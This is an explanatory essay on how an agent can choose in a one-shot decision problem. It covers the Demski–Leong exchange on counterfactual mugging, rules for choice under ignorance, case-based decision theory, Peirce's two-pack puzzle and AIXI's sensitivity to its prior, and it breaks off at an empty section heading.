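# Choosing in a one-shot decision problem, and learning about it from others

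## The claim that an untaught agent may do anything, and the reply

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. In an iterated problem, the agent faces the same choice many times and can use earlier results to guide later choices. For example, a commuter who tries two routes for a month will know which is quicker. An agent faces a one-shot problem only once, so it can't try the options first. If it has also never met anything like the problem, one may doubt whether it could choose well or badly at all.

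Abram Demski, who writes on decision theory, stated that doubt bluntly in a discussion that began in December 2019 on the online forum LessWrong. He wrote that an agent in a pure one-shot case "can do anything at all", because it has not learned yet. Chris Leong, who had opened the discussion, answered that an agent can learn about a situation without facing it, by watching others who face it or hearing about it from someone who has proved trustworthy. Neither spent more than a few paragraphs on the point, which came up during an argument about something else.

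### Counterfactual mugging

On 17 December 2019, Leong had asked why anyone should pay in counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment that Vladimir Nesov posted on the forum in March 2009. In the version in LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a coin. On tails, Omega asks you for $100. On heads, Omega pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has come up tails, and Omega is asking you for the $100.

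Before the toss, a person who is sure to pay on tails can expect 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while one who is sure to refuse can expect $0. After the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100, refusing costs nothing, and neither brings the $10,000. Paying is therefore better by the first calculation and refusing by the second, though the payoffs are the same in both.

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before it has any relevant evidence, such as one half for each side of a fair coin. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation, such as "pay if Omega asks". An updateful agent chooses what is best given everything it has observed. After seeing tails, it gives heads a probability of zero and keeps its $100. An updateless agent pays because it follows the policy that looked best before it made the observation.

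Precommitment means binding oneself in advance to an act one might not want to perform when the time comes, for example by signing a contract before the toss that carries a heavy penalty for refusing to pay on tails. An updateless agent pays without a contract because of how it ranks its options. According to the LessWrong Wiki, people generally agree that anyone who can precommit to paying should do so, and disagree only about whether someone who did not precommit should pay. Leong was asking about the latter person, to whom Omega appears once and without notice. He and Demski both favoured paying but differed over what justifies it.

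### How Demski arrived at the claim

Demski first argued for a milder claim, that no agent is perfect from the start, so one has to allow it some mistakes before it starts choosing well. Suppose an agent refuses a few muggings and then settles into paying. Whether the early refusals were irrational depends on its prior, and how it responds to any single mugging is more or less up to the agent, but it should not refuse forever. He compared this to prediction, where a person who keeps seeing the same outcome will eventually expect it, but it is not irrational to hedge for a while first.

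Leong considered someone whom Omega mugs exactly once. He pointed out that if this person may refuse a finite number of muggings, they may refuse the only one they face.

Demski accepted the consequence and went further, with an argument that runs in four steps.

1. A decision problem is well posed only if an agent could come to be confident that it is in it. Demski's example of a problem that fails is the smoking lesion, in which a lesion causes both a liking for cigarettes and cancer while smoking itself does no harm, and an agent who knows all this must decide whether to smoke. He had argued before that the usual version makes little sense as a situation in which an agent could find itself. In counterfactual mugging, the agent has to be confident that the coin was fair, that Omega predicts well, and that Omega really would have paid on heads. A stranger who walks up and asks for $100 does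 not supply that confidence by asking.
2. The agent has to learn its way to that confidence. The best justification for starting a problem with "an agent finds itself in the following situation", Demski held, is an account of learning in which a learning agent can discover that it is in the situation. Once there is such an account, it makes sense to think about the one-shot case.
3. Some agents have to learn how to reason as well. This matters most under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. In one variant of the mugging the 10,000th digit of pi replaces the coin, with odd digits counting as heads and even ones as tails. The digit is fixed, but the agent has not worked it out, and it must find out by experience which of its guesses about such things deserve trust. Nobody can then insist that a rational agent reason in some particular way,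 because the agent is still learning to reason.
4. An agent that has learned nothing has neither the confidence nor the settled way of reasoning. There is therefore no ground on which to fault its choice, whatever the choice is.

Demski agreed that it would be reasonable for such an agent not to pay, but added that any other behaviour would be equally reasonable, so the conclusion doesn't support refusing in particular.

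Demski also qualified the claim. An agent need not go through a series of muggings, he wrote, because it can learn enough about the universe to be confident that it is in one without having faced one before. He also thought the blank agent a poor object of study, because agents do not spring from a vacuum, face one decision and disappear. Evolution or a designer has made them, and he saw no difference in principle between that earlier work and thinking ahead. His claim is therefore about a hypothetical agent that he did not expect anyone to meet. It remains an open question how much of it applies to agents that have a past but face a particular problem only once.

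### Leong's reply, and how much Demski granted

Earlier in the discussion, Leong had said that an agent with enough time to think and the right starting information should be able to solve a problem it meets once. His example of such information was reliable reports of what had happened to other people who met counterfactual muggers. When Demski made the stronger claim, Leong generalized this answer and noted that Demski had already conceded it in a remark about learning enough about the universe.

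The reply depends on a distinction between three sources of learning. Direct exposure is having faced the problem oneself and seen what followed. Observation is seeing what other agents did in the problem and what they got. Testimony is being told about the problem by another agent. Suppose a man wonders whether the ice on a pond will hold him. He may have crossed it this morning, seen a neighbour of his own weight cross it, or been told that it holds by a skater who has been right about the ice all winter. He would have evidence in all three cases, but only in the first would he have had the experience that Demski's untaught agent lacks.

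The two indirect sources, observation and testimony, have different weaknesses. An observer who sees what people choose, but never how they fare, learns more about the people than about the problem. Someone who hears testimony may not have seen the events. The value of testimony depends on the speaker's reliability, which the listener may have had to check on other matters.

Demski agreed that agents can learn in these ways, but said that one has to understand learning before making arguments of this kind, and that iterated problems are the easiest setting in which to understand it. If someone thinks an agent who heard about a situation should treat it differently from one who learned by going through it repeatedly, they have to explain the difference. Demski found it more plausible that a learner handles a new problem by generalising from similar ones it has been in, which he expected to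 work much like repetition.

Leong did not dispute that iterated problems are useful for studying learning, but he wanted to set aside how the agent learns. He thought the agent should have the information the problem requires, and he was less interested in how it got it. Demski answered that he did not see how this addressed his argument. Leong replied that if learning needs to be better understood, one can look at a few iterated problems beforehand, without making this one iterated too.

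Leong and Demski were to some extent talking about different things. Leong treated learning as receiving facts, so an accurate report about Omega would be as useful as meeting Omega if it contained the same facts. Demski had in mind an agent whose way of thinking about a problem comes from its experience. Such an agent could receive every relevant fact and still be unskilled at using them.

### What "can do anything at all" might mean

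Demski's phrase admits of at least three readings, and evidence against one may leave the others standing.

The claim may be that any act is permitted, so the agent breaks no rule of rational choice whichever one they pick. His statement that any behaviour is reasonable in a one-shot case suggests this reading.

It may also be a claim about reasons, namely that nothing the agent has to go on favours one act over another. This fits the ground he gave, that the agent has not had a chance to learn. Being free to choose either act doesn't require a lack of reasons, since a woman with two excellent job offers may have strong reasons for each and be free to take either. But if an agent has no reason for or against any act, it is hard to see what could forbid one. An agent without evidence may still have reasons, however, because it may have a prior, which combined with the payoffs gives each option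 an expected value. The usual rule requires an agent to take the option with the highest expected value, so even a slight difference would then settle the choice. Much of the dispute is about whether a prior based on no evidence can determine what the agent must do.

On a third reading, the claim is that an observer cannot tell from one act whether the agent is rational. Demski said something close to this: we cannot call an agent right or wrong for refusing a mugging over the fifth digit of pi, because that depends on its prior. The same is true of ordinary choices. If a man turns down a bet on a horse at generous odds, he has chosen sensibly if he believes the horse is lame and foolishly if he believes it will win, and a bystander who sees only the refusal learns little about which it was. A long record would tell the bystander more, which may be why Demski was willing to criticise an agent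 that refuses forever. This reading is the weakest of the three, since it allows that the man may have chosen badly given his own beliefs. Only an act that no prior could make sensible would refute it, such as taking an option that is worse than another whatever happens.

The agent can act on any of these readings. A shopper with no reason to prefer one of several identical tins still takes one. Often the agent also cannot abstain, since a person who faces Omega at a loss and does nothing has kept the $100.

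### Three things in the word "one-shot"

"One-shot" covers three different conditions: the problem occurs only once for the agent, the agent lacks information about it, and the agent has no practice in reasoning about similar problems. The inference from "it happens once" to "the agent has not learned" is therefore less direct than it looks.

Any of these can be present without the others. Someone who buys a single raffle ticket, knowing how many tickets there are and what the prize is worth, faces the choice only once but needs no more information or practice. A person who has read the rules of chess but never played has full information about the game but no practice. An experienced poker player who spends one evening playing against strangers has plenty of practice but knows little about the other players. Repetition does not guarantee information either, since a person can take a pill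 every day for years without finding out whether it works.

Demski's "pure" case is the one in which all three conditions hold. His own work describes how an agent can get practice without repetition. Fifteen months before the exchange with Leong, he had argued in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (abramdemski 2018) that every game is in a sense iterated. On that account, an agent predicts what will happen in its current problem by comparing it with similar, smaller ones. In the discussion, he gave the example of a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. If a fresh logical inductor is given a long time to think about a single question, it works on all sorts of other questions and trains its judgement on those. By the time it plays a game for the first and only time, it has worked through many very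 similar games. Demski could therefore say both that every game is iterated, in his sense, and that a pure one-shot agent may do anything, because the pure agent has had no such practice.

Leong's reply supplies information, while Demski's reservation is mostly about practice. The cases below differ in whether the agent has information or practice. Newcomb's problem appears near the end. In it, a predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone and leave a second box, which holds a small, certain sum.

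| Case | Repetition | Information about the problem | Practice in such reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unmarked buttons | missing | missing | present |
| One draw from a pack of known odds | missing | present, from the stated odds | present |
| A general learning agent at its first step | missing so far; more steps follow | missing | missing |
| Two buttons that other people have pressed | missing | present, by observation | present |
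| A game that people play once, with no record | missing | partly missing: players know the rules but not one another | present |
| The same kind of game, with a record or advice | missing | present, by observation or testimony | present |
| Whether to have a first child | missing | testimony in plenty; its worth is in dispute | partly missing |
| Newcomb's problem, with the predictor's record | missing | present, by observation | mostly missing |
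| Counterfactual mugging, known at second hand | missing | present as far as observation and testimony can supply it | mostly missing |

The entries for practice describe an ordinary adult, except in the row for the learning agent. A reader who has spent an evening on Newcomb's problem or the mugging has already had some practice.

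## Two unmarked buttons, and one draw from a pack of known odds

You are in a room with two identical buttons, and you may press one of them once. One gives you a utility of 1 and the other gives 0, where utility measures how much you value a result. Nobody has used the room before, and you have no idea which button is which. This is close to Demski's pure case, except that you can reason as well as any other adult and you know what utilities a button might give.

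| | The left button pays | The right button pays |
|---|---|---|
| Press left | 1 | 0 |
| Press right | 0 | 1 |

Decision theorists call this a choice under ignorance. You can list the possible states of the world and what each act would yield in each, but you have no probabilities for the states. In *Games Against Nature*, Milnor (1951) studied several rules for such choices through their axioms.

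Under maximin, you take the act whose worst result is best. Either button may pay 0, so they tie. Under the principle of insufficient reason, you give two states equal probabilities when you have no reason to think one more likely than the other. Each button then has an expected utility of 1/2, so they tie again. Maximising expected utility produces a tie only because the probabilities are equal. If you gave the left button a 51% chance of paying, for no good reason, its expected utility would be 0.51 against 0.49 for the right, and you would have to press the left button.

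Under minimax regret, you choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Pressing either button risks a regret of 1. If you let a fair coin decide, you have a 1/2 chance of pressing the wrong button in either state, so your expected regret is 1/2. The coin is therefore better under minimax regret. It is also better under maximin applied to expected payoffs, because it is worth 1/2 in both states, while either button may be worth 0. If you assign the two states equal probabilities, the coin has the same expected payoff as either button.

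The coin's advantage lasts only until it lands, because you then have to press a button and risk a regret of 1. A coin is most useful if somebody has set up the room to make you lose. Someone who knows that most visitors press the left button can put the prize on the right, but can't predict how a coin will land.

### Picking and choosing

Most people in this room would do what the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called picking. As Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing*, they said that a person chooses when they take an alternative because they prefer it, and picks when they are indifferent and take one without a reason to prefer it. Sunstein thinks people pick a great deal, in shops and even in voting booths, and that it is often sensible because it is easier than choosing.

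Picking differs from tossing a coin. Stone's *The Concept of Picking* distinguishes it from formal lotteries and from acting on a hunch. Someone who just presses the nearer button has picked, but they may have a habit that someone else could predict, so picking does not give the protection that justifies tossing a coin under minimax regret.

The buttons also differ from the identical tins of the previous section. Any tin would serve the shopper equally well, whereas one button is better than the other and you are indifferent only because you don't know which. With equal probabilities, your expected payoff is 1/2. It would be 1 if a reliable person told you which button to press, so it would be worth giving up anything less than 1/2 to be told. Being told which of two identical tins to take would be worth nothing. So an agent with no reason to prefer either act can still have a strong reason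 to look for evidence first.

### Known payoffs and an unknown state

Now suppose there are three options with unequal payoffs. You know the payoffs but have no idea which of two states is actual.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Worst payoff | Expected utility at equal probabilities | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| C | 0 | 30 | 0 | 15 | 70 |

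An option's regret in each state is the best payoff in that column minus the option's own payoff (TU Delft lecture slides, 2010). The best payoffs are 40 in state 1 and 100 in state 2, so A has regrets of 40 and 0, B of 0 and 50, and C of 40 and 70. According to the slides, minimax regret is a good rule for elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards.

You now take B under maximin, but A under equal probabilities or minimax regret. If you can randomise, as you could with the coin in the room, then under minimax regret you take A with probability 5/9 and B with probability 4/9. The expected regret is then about 22 in either state.

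All of these rules are open to objection. Maximin ignores everything except the worst payoff, so you would take B even if A paid a million in state 2. If you assign equal probabilities, your choice can depend on how you divide up the states. *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) gives an example in which one option pays 8 or 2 and the other pays 1 or 7. With two equally probable states, the averages are 5 and 4, so the first option wins. But if you split the second state into two with the same payoffs, perhaps according to whether it is raining somewhere irrelevant, the averages become 4 and 5, and the second option wins. Splitting state 1 in the table above would similarly change the choice from A to B.

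Under minimax regret, adding an option can change your choice among the existing ones. Suppose that a fourth option pays 90 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. The largest regrets are now 90 for A, 50 for B, 90 for C and 100 for the new option, so you should switch from A to B, even though you won't take the new option. Eric Maskin's *Decision-Making Under Ignorance* includes a condition that rules this out. If adding options makes a previously acceptable option unacceptable, at least one of the added options must be acceptable. Together with another of his conditions, this is equivalent to an axiom in the work of Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, whose 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions* compared these rules at length.

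The economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz instead required that duplicating a state should make no difference. They showed that, given some further conditions, a rule can then depend only on the best and worst payoff of each option. Hurwicz had proposed one such rule in 1951, before Milnor's paper appeared, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). It gives the best payoff a weight α, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the agent's optimism, and the worst payoff a weight of 1 − α. A then scores 100α and B scores 40 + 10α, so an agent takes A if α is above 4/9 and B if it is below, but ignorance alone doesn't determine α.

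All these rules reject C. It does worse than B in both states, so B dominates it. Maskin's paper distinguishes several versions of the dominance principle. The weakest, which Arrow and Hurwicz used, requires only that if C is acceptable, then so is any option that does at least as well in every state. Accepting all three options would satisfy it. Milnor's strong domination excludes C because B is strictly better in both states.

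Dominance arguments usually assume that the act doesn't influence the state, which causes trouble in Newcomb's problem. That assumption isn't needed here, because B pays at least 40 and C pays at most 30.

### What ignorance permits

The disagreement between A and B need not mean that one rule is right and the others wrong. An agent without evidence may have no single probability for state 2, and we can represent the agent by a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists such imprecise probabilities as one of four major challenges to the view that expected utility theory characterises all rational preferences.

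On a permissive rule for such agents, an option is permissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one probability in the set. Let p be the probability of state 2. The expected utilities are:

- A: 100p
- B: 40 + 10p
- C: 30p

A is best when p is above 4/9, and B is best when p is below it. C beats B only if 20p is more than 40, which is impossible because p is at most 1. If complete ignorance means that every value of p from 0 to 1 is in the set, A and B are both permissible and C is not.

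The permissive rule is slightly stricter than dominance. Suppose option D pays 10 in state 1 and 60 in state 2. Neither A nor B dominates D, since D pays more than A in state 1 and more than B in state 2. But no value of p makes D best, because tossing a coin between A and B has a higher expected payoff in both states (20 in state 1 and 75 in state 2).

Permissibility also differs from a tie. If two options tie, a small improvement to one settles the choice. But adding 1 to both payoffs of A still leaves B best whenever p is low, so both options remain permissible. Putnam's *Rationality in Decision Theory and in Ethics* defends a similar distinction between being indifferent between two things and finding them incomparable. His example is a man torn between an ascetic religious life and a life of pleasure. Within the life of pleasure, he would prefer a responsive lover to an unresponsive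 one, but he ranks neither version above or below the ascetic life. The example concerns values rather than probabilities, but in both cases the agent can lack a ranking without being indifferent.

Demski's claim that an untaught agent "can do anything at all" is therefore too strong for an agent that knows its payoffs. Taking C is a mistake, and a bystander can see this without knowing the agent's prior. The claim is much more plausible for A and B, at least if rationality doesn't require a single probability.

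But knowing the payoffs is already information. If you had to choose between three sealed envelopes containing A, B and C, you would have no reason to avoid the one with C in it. Demski could reply that his pure agent is in that position and has never seen a payoff table. Each further piece of information would then narrow the choices it may make. The table would rule out C, and learning from someone trustworthy that state 2 is at least as likely as state 1 would rule out B too. The results of earlier visitors can reduce regret in the room with two buttons in much the same way.

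### Choosing from an empty memory

In *Case-Based Decision Theory* (1992), the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler present a theory for agents that have no payoff table, probabilities or list of states. Such an agent judges each act only by how that act turned out in similar problems.

A case consists of a problem q, an act a and a result r. When the agent faces a new problem p, it scores each act with the rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) describe, which one can write as

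U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × u(r),

where the sum runs over the remembered cases of act a, u(r) is the utility of the result, and s(p, q) is the similarity between the old problem and the new one. The agent takes the act with the highest score.

Suppose a traveller can reach an island by ferry or by small plane. She remembers one ferry trip with a utility of 3 and a similarity of 0.5 to the present journey, and another with a utility of −1 and a similarity of 0.8. The ferry scores 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. Her only flight had a utility of 2 and a similarity of 0.3, so the plane scores 0.6, and she takes the ferry.

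If her memory were empty, every act would score 0 because there would be no cases to add up, and she could do anything, as Demski's agent can. The rule alone would not lead her to avoid C, because the formula doesn't use payoffs that she has only been told about. She could imagine taking C and treat the imagined result as a case, but then her memory would no longer be empty.

An untried act also scores 0 when the memory is not empty, so 0 works as an aspiration level. An agent will stay with an act whose record adds up to more than 0, and will prefer an untried act to one whose record adds up to less than 0.

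A case consists of a problem, an act and a result, so the formula can use someone else's experience if the agent knows how it turned out. If a friend tells the traveller about a miserable ferry trip on the same route, with a utility of −2 and a similarity of 0.9, the ferry's score falls from 0.7 to −1.1, and she should fly. She might give the case less weight if her friend gets seasick and she does not. This fits Leong's reply well, because a case can enter the memory through observation or testimony as well as direct exposure.

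It also fits Demski's remark that a learner probably handles a new problem by generalising from similar ones. *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1997) extends the theory to similarity between acts, so someone who has never pressed this particular button could draw on experience of other buttons. Few adults would then enter the room with a completely empty memory. But the agent needs a way to judge similarity before it has any cases, and the theory doesn't provide one. Similarity plays a role here like that of the prior in expected utility theory, and learning agents depend on a prior too.

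In *Case-Based Optimization* (1993), Gilboa and Schmeidler also showed that agents who adjust their aspirations in a way that is both realistic and ambitious will learn to maximise expected utility if the problem repeats for long enough. The result doesn't apply to someone who chooses only once.

### Peirce's two packs

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce doubted in *The Doctrine of Chances* (March 1878) that knowing the exact odds is all an agent needs when it will choose only once.

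Peirce imagined a man who must draw one card from either of two packs. One pack contains 25 red cards and one black, and the other contains 25 black cards and one red. A red card takes him to eternal happiness and a black one to eternal misery. His chance of happiness is 25/26 (about 96%) with the mostly red pack and 1/26 (about 4%) with the other. Peirce thought it would be foolish to deny that the man ought to prefer the mostly red pack.

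He found it hard to explain why. On his view at the time, a probability is the proportion of cases in which a kind of inference leads to a true conclusion, so it applies to a series of inferences and not to a single one, which is either true or false. If the man draws the black card from the mostly red pack, he may say that he followed reason, but for Peirce that would only prove his reason worthless. If he draws a red card, he can regard it only as a happy accident. He can't even say that he might have done worse with the other pack, because Peirce held that a hypothetical statement like this means nothing about a single case.

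A lifetime of choices has the same difficulty as the single draw and differs from it only in degree, because a person takes only a finite number of risks and the results may not match the probabilities. Peirce's example is a gambler who doubles his stake after every loss. If he loses $1, $2 and $4 and then wins $8, he is $1 ahead, but if he plays for long enough, a run of losses will ruin him. Peirce thought that even a careful insurance company must eventually fail in this way.

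Peirce's solution was to extend the chooser's interests to other people. Suppose 2,600 people face the two packs. If they all draw from the mostly red one, about 2,500 will be happy and 100 miserable. If they all draw from the other, those numbers will be roughly reversed. Someone who cares equally about all of them therefore has a reason to favour the mostly red pack. Peirce concluded that "logic is rooted in the social principle", meaning that to be logical a person must identify with a community that has no fixed limit. He did not require everyone to be so selfless. A man who cares mainly about himself can recognise that a selfless person would take the mostly red pack, and do the same.

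Peirce still held part of this view in 1903, when he denied in *Lowell Lecture VI* that information about chances involves knowledge of future individual instances. But by 1910, in notes later reprinted as *Notes on the Doctrine of Chances* (1978), he distinguished an endless series of acts from a "would-be", a disposition comparable to a habit. A pack or a die can have such a disposition even if nobody ever uses it twice.

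### Why follow the odds once?

Putnam admired the puzzle but rejected the solution. In his version each pack has 25 cards, so the better arrangement gives odds of 24 to 1. He wrote that he would choose it first and foremost to avoid misery in his own case, not to support a policy that benefits mankind. He also objected that if people should be reasonable only because it brings better results in the long run, a man's reasons for following the odds should weaken sharply as he nears death and has few gambles left.

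Putnam didn't think the obvious answers helped either. Telling the man to take the better pack because it will probably give him a red card only repeats the advice to follow the probabilities. Putnam still held that the man ought to follow them. He thought people have a basic obligation to be reasonable, which they can't derive from anything else, and he borrowed Wittgenstein's image of a spade turned by bedrock.

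Levy (2007), in *Baumann on the Monty Hall problem and single-case probabilities*, attributes to Putnam the view that, in a single game, preferring a 99% chance of winning is no more rational than preferring a 1% chance. Putnam's text doesn't support this. He held nearly the opposite view, that following the odds is rational even in a situation that can't recur.

Levy's argument is still useful. He was answering Peter Baumann, who had denied that probabilities apply to a single round of the Monty Hall game. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host deliberately opens another that he knows is empty, and the contestant may then switch to the remaining door. Contestants who always switch win about two thirds of the time. Baumann thought this didn't make it rational to switch if one plays only once. Levy replied that Baumann had the explanation backwards. Switching wins two thirds of a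 long series because the way the game works gives it a two-thirds chance of winning each time. Likewise, the mostly red pack would yield red in 25 of 26 draws over the long run because of the cards it contains, and it contains those same cards on the first draw.

This answers Peirce's claim that probability has no meaning in a single case. It doesn't fully answer Putnam, who could grant that the chance belongs to this one draw and still ask why a high chance is a reason to act.

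A dominance argument gets a little further. Suppose the positions in each shuffled pack are numbered from 1 to 26, with the black card in the mostly red pack at position 1 and the red card in the other pack at position 2. A random number decides which position you draw from. On a 1 you get black from either pack, and on a 2 you get red from either. On the other 24 numbers you get red from the mostly red pack and black from the other. So the mostly red pack never does worse and usually does better. The argument assumes that the odd card's position makes no difference, provided every position is equally likely to be drawn. Someone who accepts this already treats equal chances as equally good in a single draw. That is a weaker assumption than Peirce's puzzle seemed to require, but in 1878 Peirce could still have rejected it.

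Expected utility theory gives the same answer for any finite utilities. If happiness has utility h and misery has utility m, the mostly red pack is better by (24/26) × (h − m), which is positive whenever happiness is better than misery. If happiness were infinitely good and misery infinitely bad, neither pack would have a defined expected utility, because positive and negative infinities have no definite sum. Putnam suggested "an easy death" and "a hard death" as alternatives for readers who dislike the idea of immortality, and these also avoid the problem.

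The theory doesn't need a long run to justify it, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* describes the long-run argument and several objections to it. The argument is that, by the laws of large numbers, the average result of many independent repetitions will very probably be close to the expected value. But people choose a career or a spouse only a few times, and repetitions may not be independent, as when one failed course of antibiotics makes the next more likely to fail. Even in a long series, the result is only highly probable, so anyone who relies on it must already think that high probability is a good guide to action, which is what Peirce's lone chooser wanted explained.

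The alternative is to start from preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy certain axioms, one can assign utilities so that it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The axioms concern what the agent prefers now, so they apply even if it faces only one lottery in its life. A critic can dispute the axioms, as Putnam's example of the two ways of life illustrates, but can't reject them just because the choice won't recur.

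Peirce's example is also unusually easy, because the option with the higher expected utility will probably turn out better even in a single draw. *On expected utility, part 1* discusses a harder case, in which you can save one person for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The gamble saves ten people on average, but if you take it once you will probably save nobody. If you could take it 100 times independently, you would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Dominance doesn't help with the single choice, since the certain option does better 99% of the time. To justify the gamble, you need the stronger axioms of expected utility theory and the judgement that saving 1,000 people is more than 100 times as good as saving one.

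## A general learning agent at its first step

Peirce's chooser knew what each pack contained. Demski's untaught agent has no such information, but it needs some rule for turning experience into expectations if it is ever to learn. The best-studied agent that starts with only such a rule is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no computer can run, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI makes a long series of choices, but it has no experience before the first one, so one can ask whether any first act would be a mistake.

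### How AIXI chooses

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that sets the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. AIXI considers every environment that a program can compute and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Its prior weight for an environment ν is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of its shortest program. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long, about one in a million.

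After a history h of actions, observations and rewards, AIXI follows the policy π that maximises

Σ w(ν | h) × V(π, ν, h),

where the sum runs over all the environments. V(π, ν, h) is the reward the agent can expect if it follows π in ν from now on, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight w(ν | h) is proportional to 2^(−K(ν)) times the probability that ν gave to what the agent has seen, so environments that predict badly lose weight. At the first step h is empty, and only the prior counts.

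The agent must choose one policy without knowing which environment it is in, so it maximises the sum over all environments. The formula in *Quantum AIXI* (2025) instead maximises over later actions separately for each environment, which would let the agent plan as if it were about to learn which environment it is in.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, though another agent may do better in a particular environment.

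### An action the agent never tries

A small example shows how such an agent can go wrong. Suppose it has two actions and knows that A gives a reward of 0.5 per step. It assigns probability 0.6 to the hypothesis that B leads to a reward of 0 for ever, whatever it does afterwards, and 0.4 to the hypothesis that B gives a reward of 1 per step for ever. B's expected reward is then 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 per step, so the agent takes A.

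It takes A at the second step too, because both hypotheses predict the same results from A, so the probabilities have not changed. After a million steps they are still 0.6 and 0.4. If B in fact yields 1, the agent loses 0.5 at every step and never finds out.

The difficulty arises because the agent can never return to A after a bad B. Suppose instead that it could return after one step. Over n steps, trying B first would then give an expected total of 0.7n − 0.3, compared with 0.5n for always taking A. Trying B would be worthwhile with two or more steps left, because the agent could use what it learned. With only one step left, it would still take A.

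### Bad reference machines

The 0.6 in the example was arbitrary. AIXI gives shorter programs more prior weight, but that does not by itself rule out such priors, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Theorists fix the language by choosing a reference machine, a universal Turing machine that can run any program.

The choice of machine matters little for pure prediction. A program for one machine will run on another with a translator added, so changing the machine changes K by at most a constant. When a predictor with this kind of prior forecasts a deterministic computable sequence, its number of errors is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the machine therefore adds at most a fixed number of errors.

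*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI has no such guarantee. A predictor sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed correctly, while an agent sees only what follows the action it took. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy but may stay wrong about everything else.

Their main example is the dogmatic prior. A universal mixture is a weighted average of all the environments, each with a positive weight. The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there are finitely many possible actions and percepts, and that the agent discounts future rewards so that their total is finite. Take any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any number ε above 0. Then there is another universal mixture ξ′ under which the action that π prescribes is the only optimal action after every history that is consistent with π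 and at which π has a value above ε under ξ.

To prove it, Leike and Hutter built an environment that behaves like ξ as long as the agent follows π and gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. They combined this environment with ξ in the ratio 1 to ε.

- Deviating brings 0 in the punishing environment and at most 1 under ξ, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
- Following π is worth exactly what it is worth under ξ, which is more than ε by assumption.
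- While the agent follows π, the two components predict the same percepts, so no evidence can shift the weights between them.

With ε = 0.01, the agent follows π as long as it expects more than a hundredth of the maximum reward. This policy might be to take the same action at every step, or to predict a sequence of bits by a method that gets only every third bit right, though random guessing would get half right. If the value of π falls low enough, the agent may deviate because it has little to lose. An agent that considers only the next reward can't be deterred in this way, and AIXI with a horizon of one step does succeed at sequence prediction.

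*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) is therefore wrong to claim that AIXI eventually behaves optimally if the true environment has a nonzero prior probability. A dogmatic prior gives every environment a positive probability, but the agent may never try the best action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states the position correctly and cites the dogmatic prior as the notable counterexample.

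Leike and Hutter also constructed an indifference prior, which makes every policy optimal for an agent that cares about only a fixed number of steps. Suppose there is one step and two actions. The machine that defines the prior reads the first bit of every program as a switch. If the bit is 0, the environment receives the agent's action, and if it is 1, the environment receives the opposite action. The two settings have equal weight, so the agent expects the same result from either action, like someone who thinks two unmarked buttons are equally likely to be the right one. For a longer lifetime the machine needs one switch per step, so every program on it is at least as long as the lifetime. Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural.

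### Measured intelligence and Pareto optimality

These results also affect attempts to measure an agent's intelligence. In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed scoring an agent by its average performance across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same machine as the measure. But Leike and Hutter showed that an AIXI built on a different machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, any computable policy, including one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the measure uses a suitable machine.

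One proof concerns only AIXI's first action, a. It uses an environment in which starting with a gives a reward of 0 forever and starting with any other action gives a reward of 1 forever. If this environment has 99% of the weight in the measure, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

Pareto optimality uses no weights, so it might avoid this dependence. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

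The proof relies on the fact that every policy has an environment that rewards exactly what it does. Suppose another policy were at least as good as π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then act differently after some history. Consider an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action is the one π would take, and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment π does better than the other policy, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to store one history and one action.

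Dominance rules out no act here, although it ruled out option C in the previous section, where there were only two possible states. If the table had included a third state in which C paid 1,000 and B paid nothing, B would not have dominated C. For every act, the class of all computable environments contains a state in which that act pays more than the alternatives. Dominance therefore restricts an agent that knows what its options might pay, but not one that must treat every computable environment as possible.

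### Criteria that hold only in the limit

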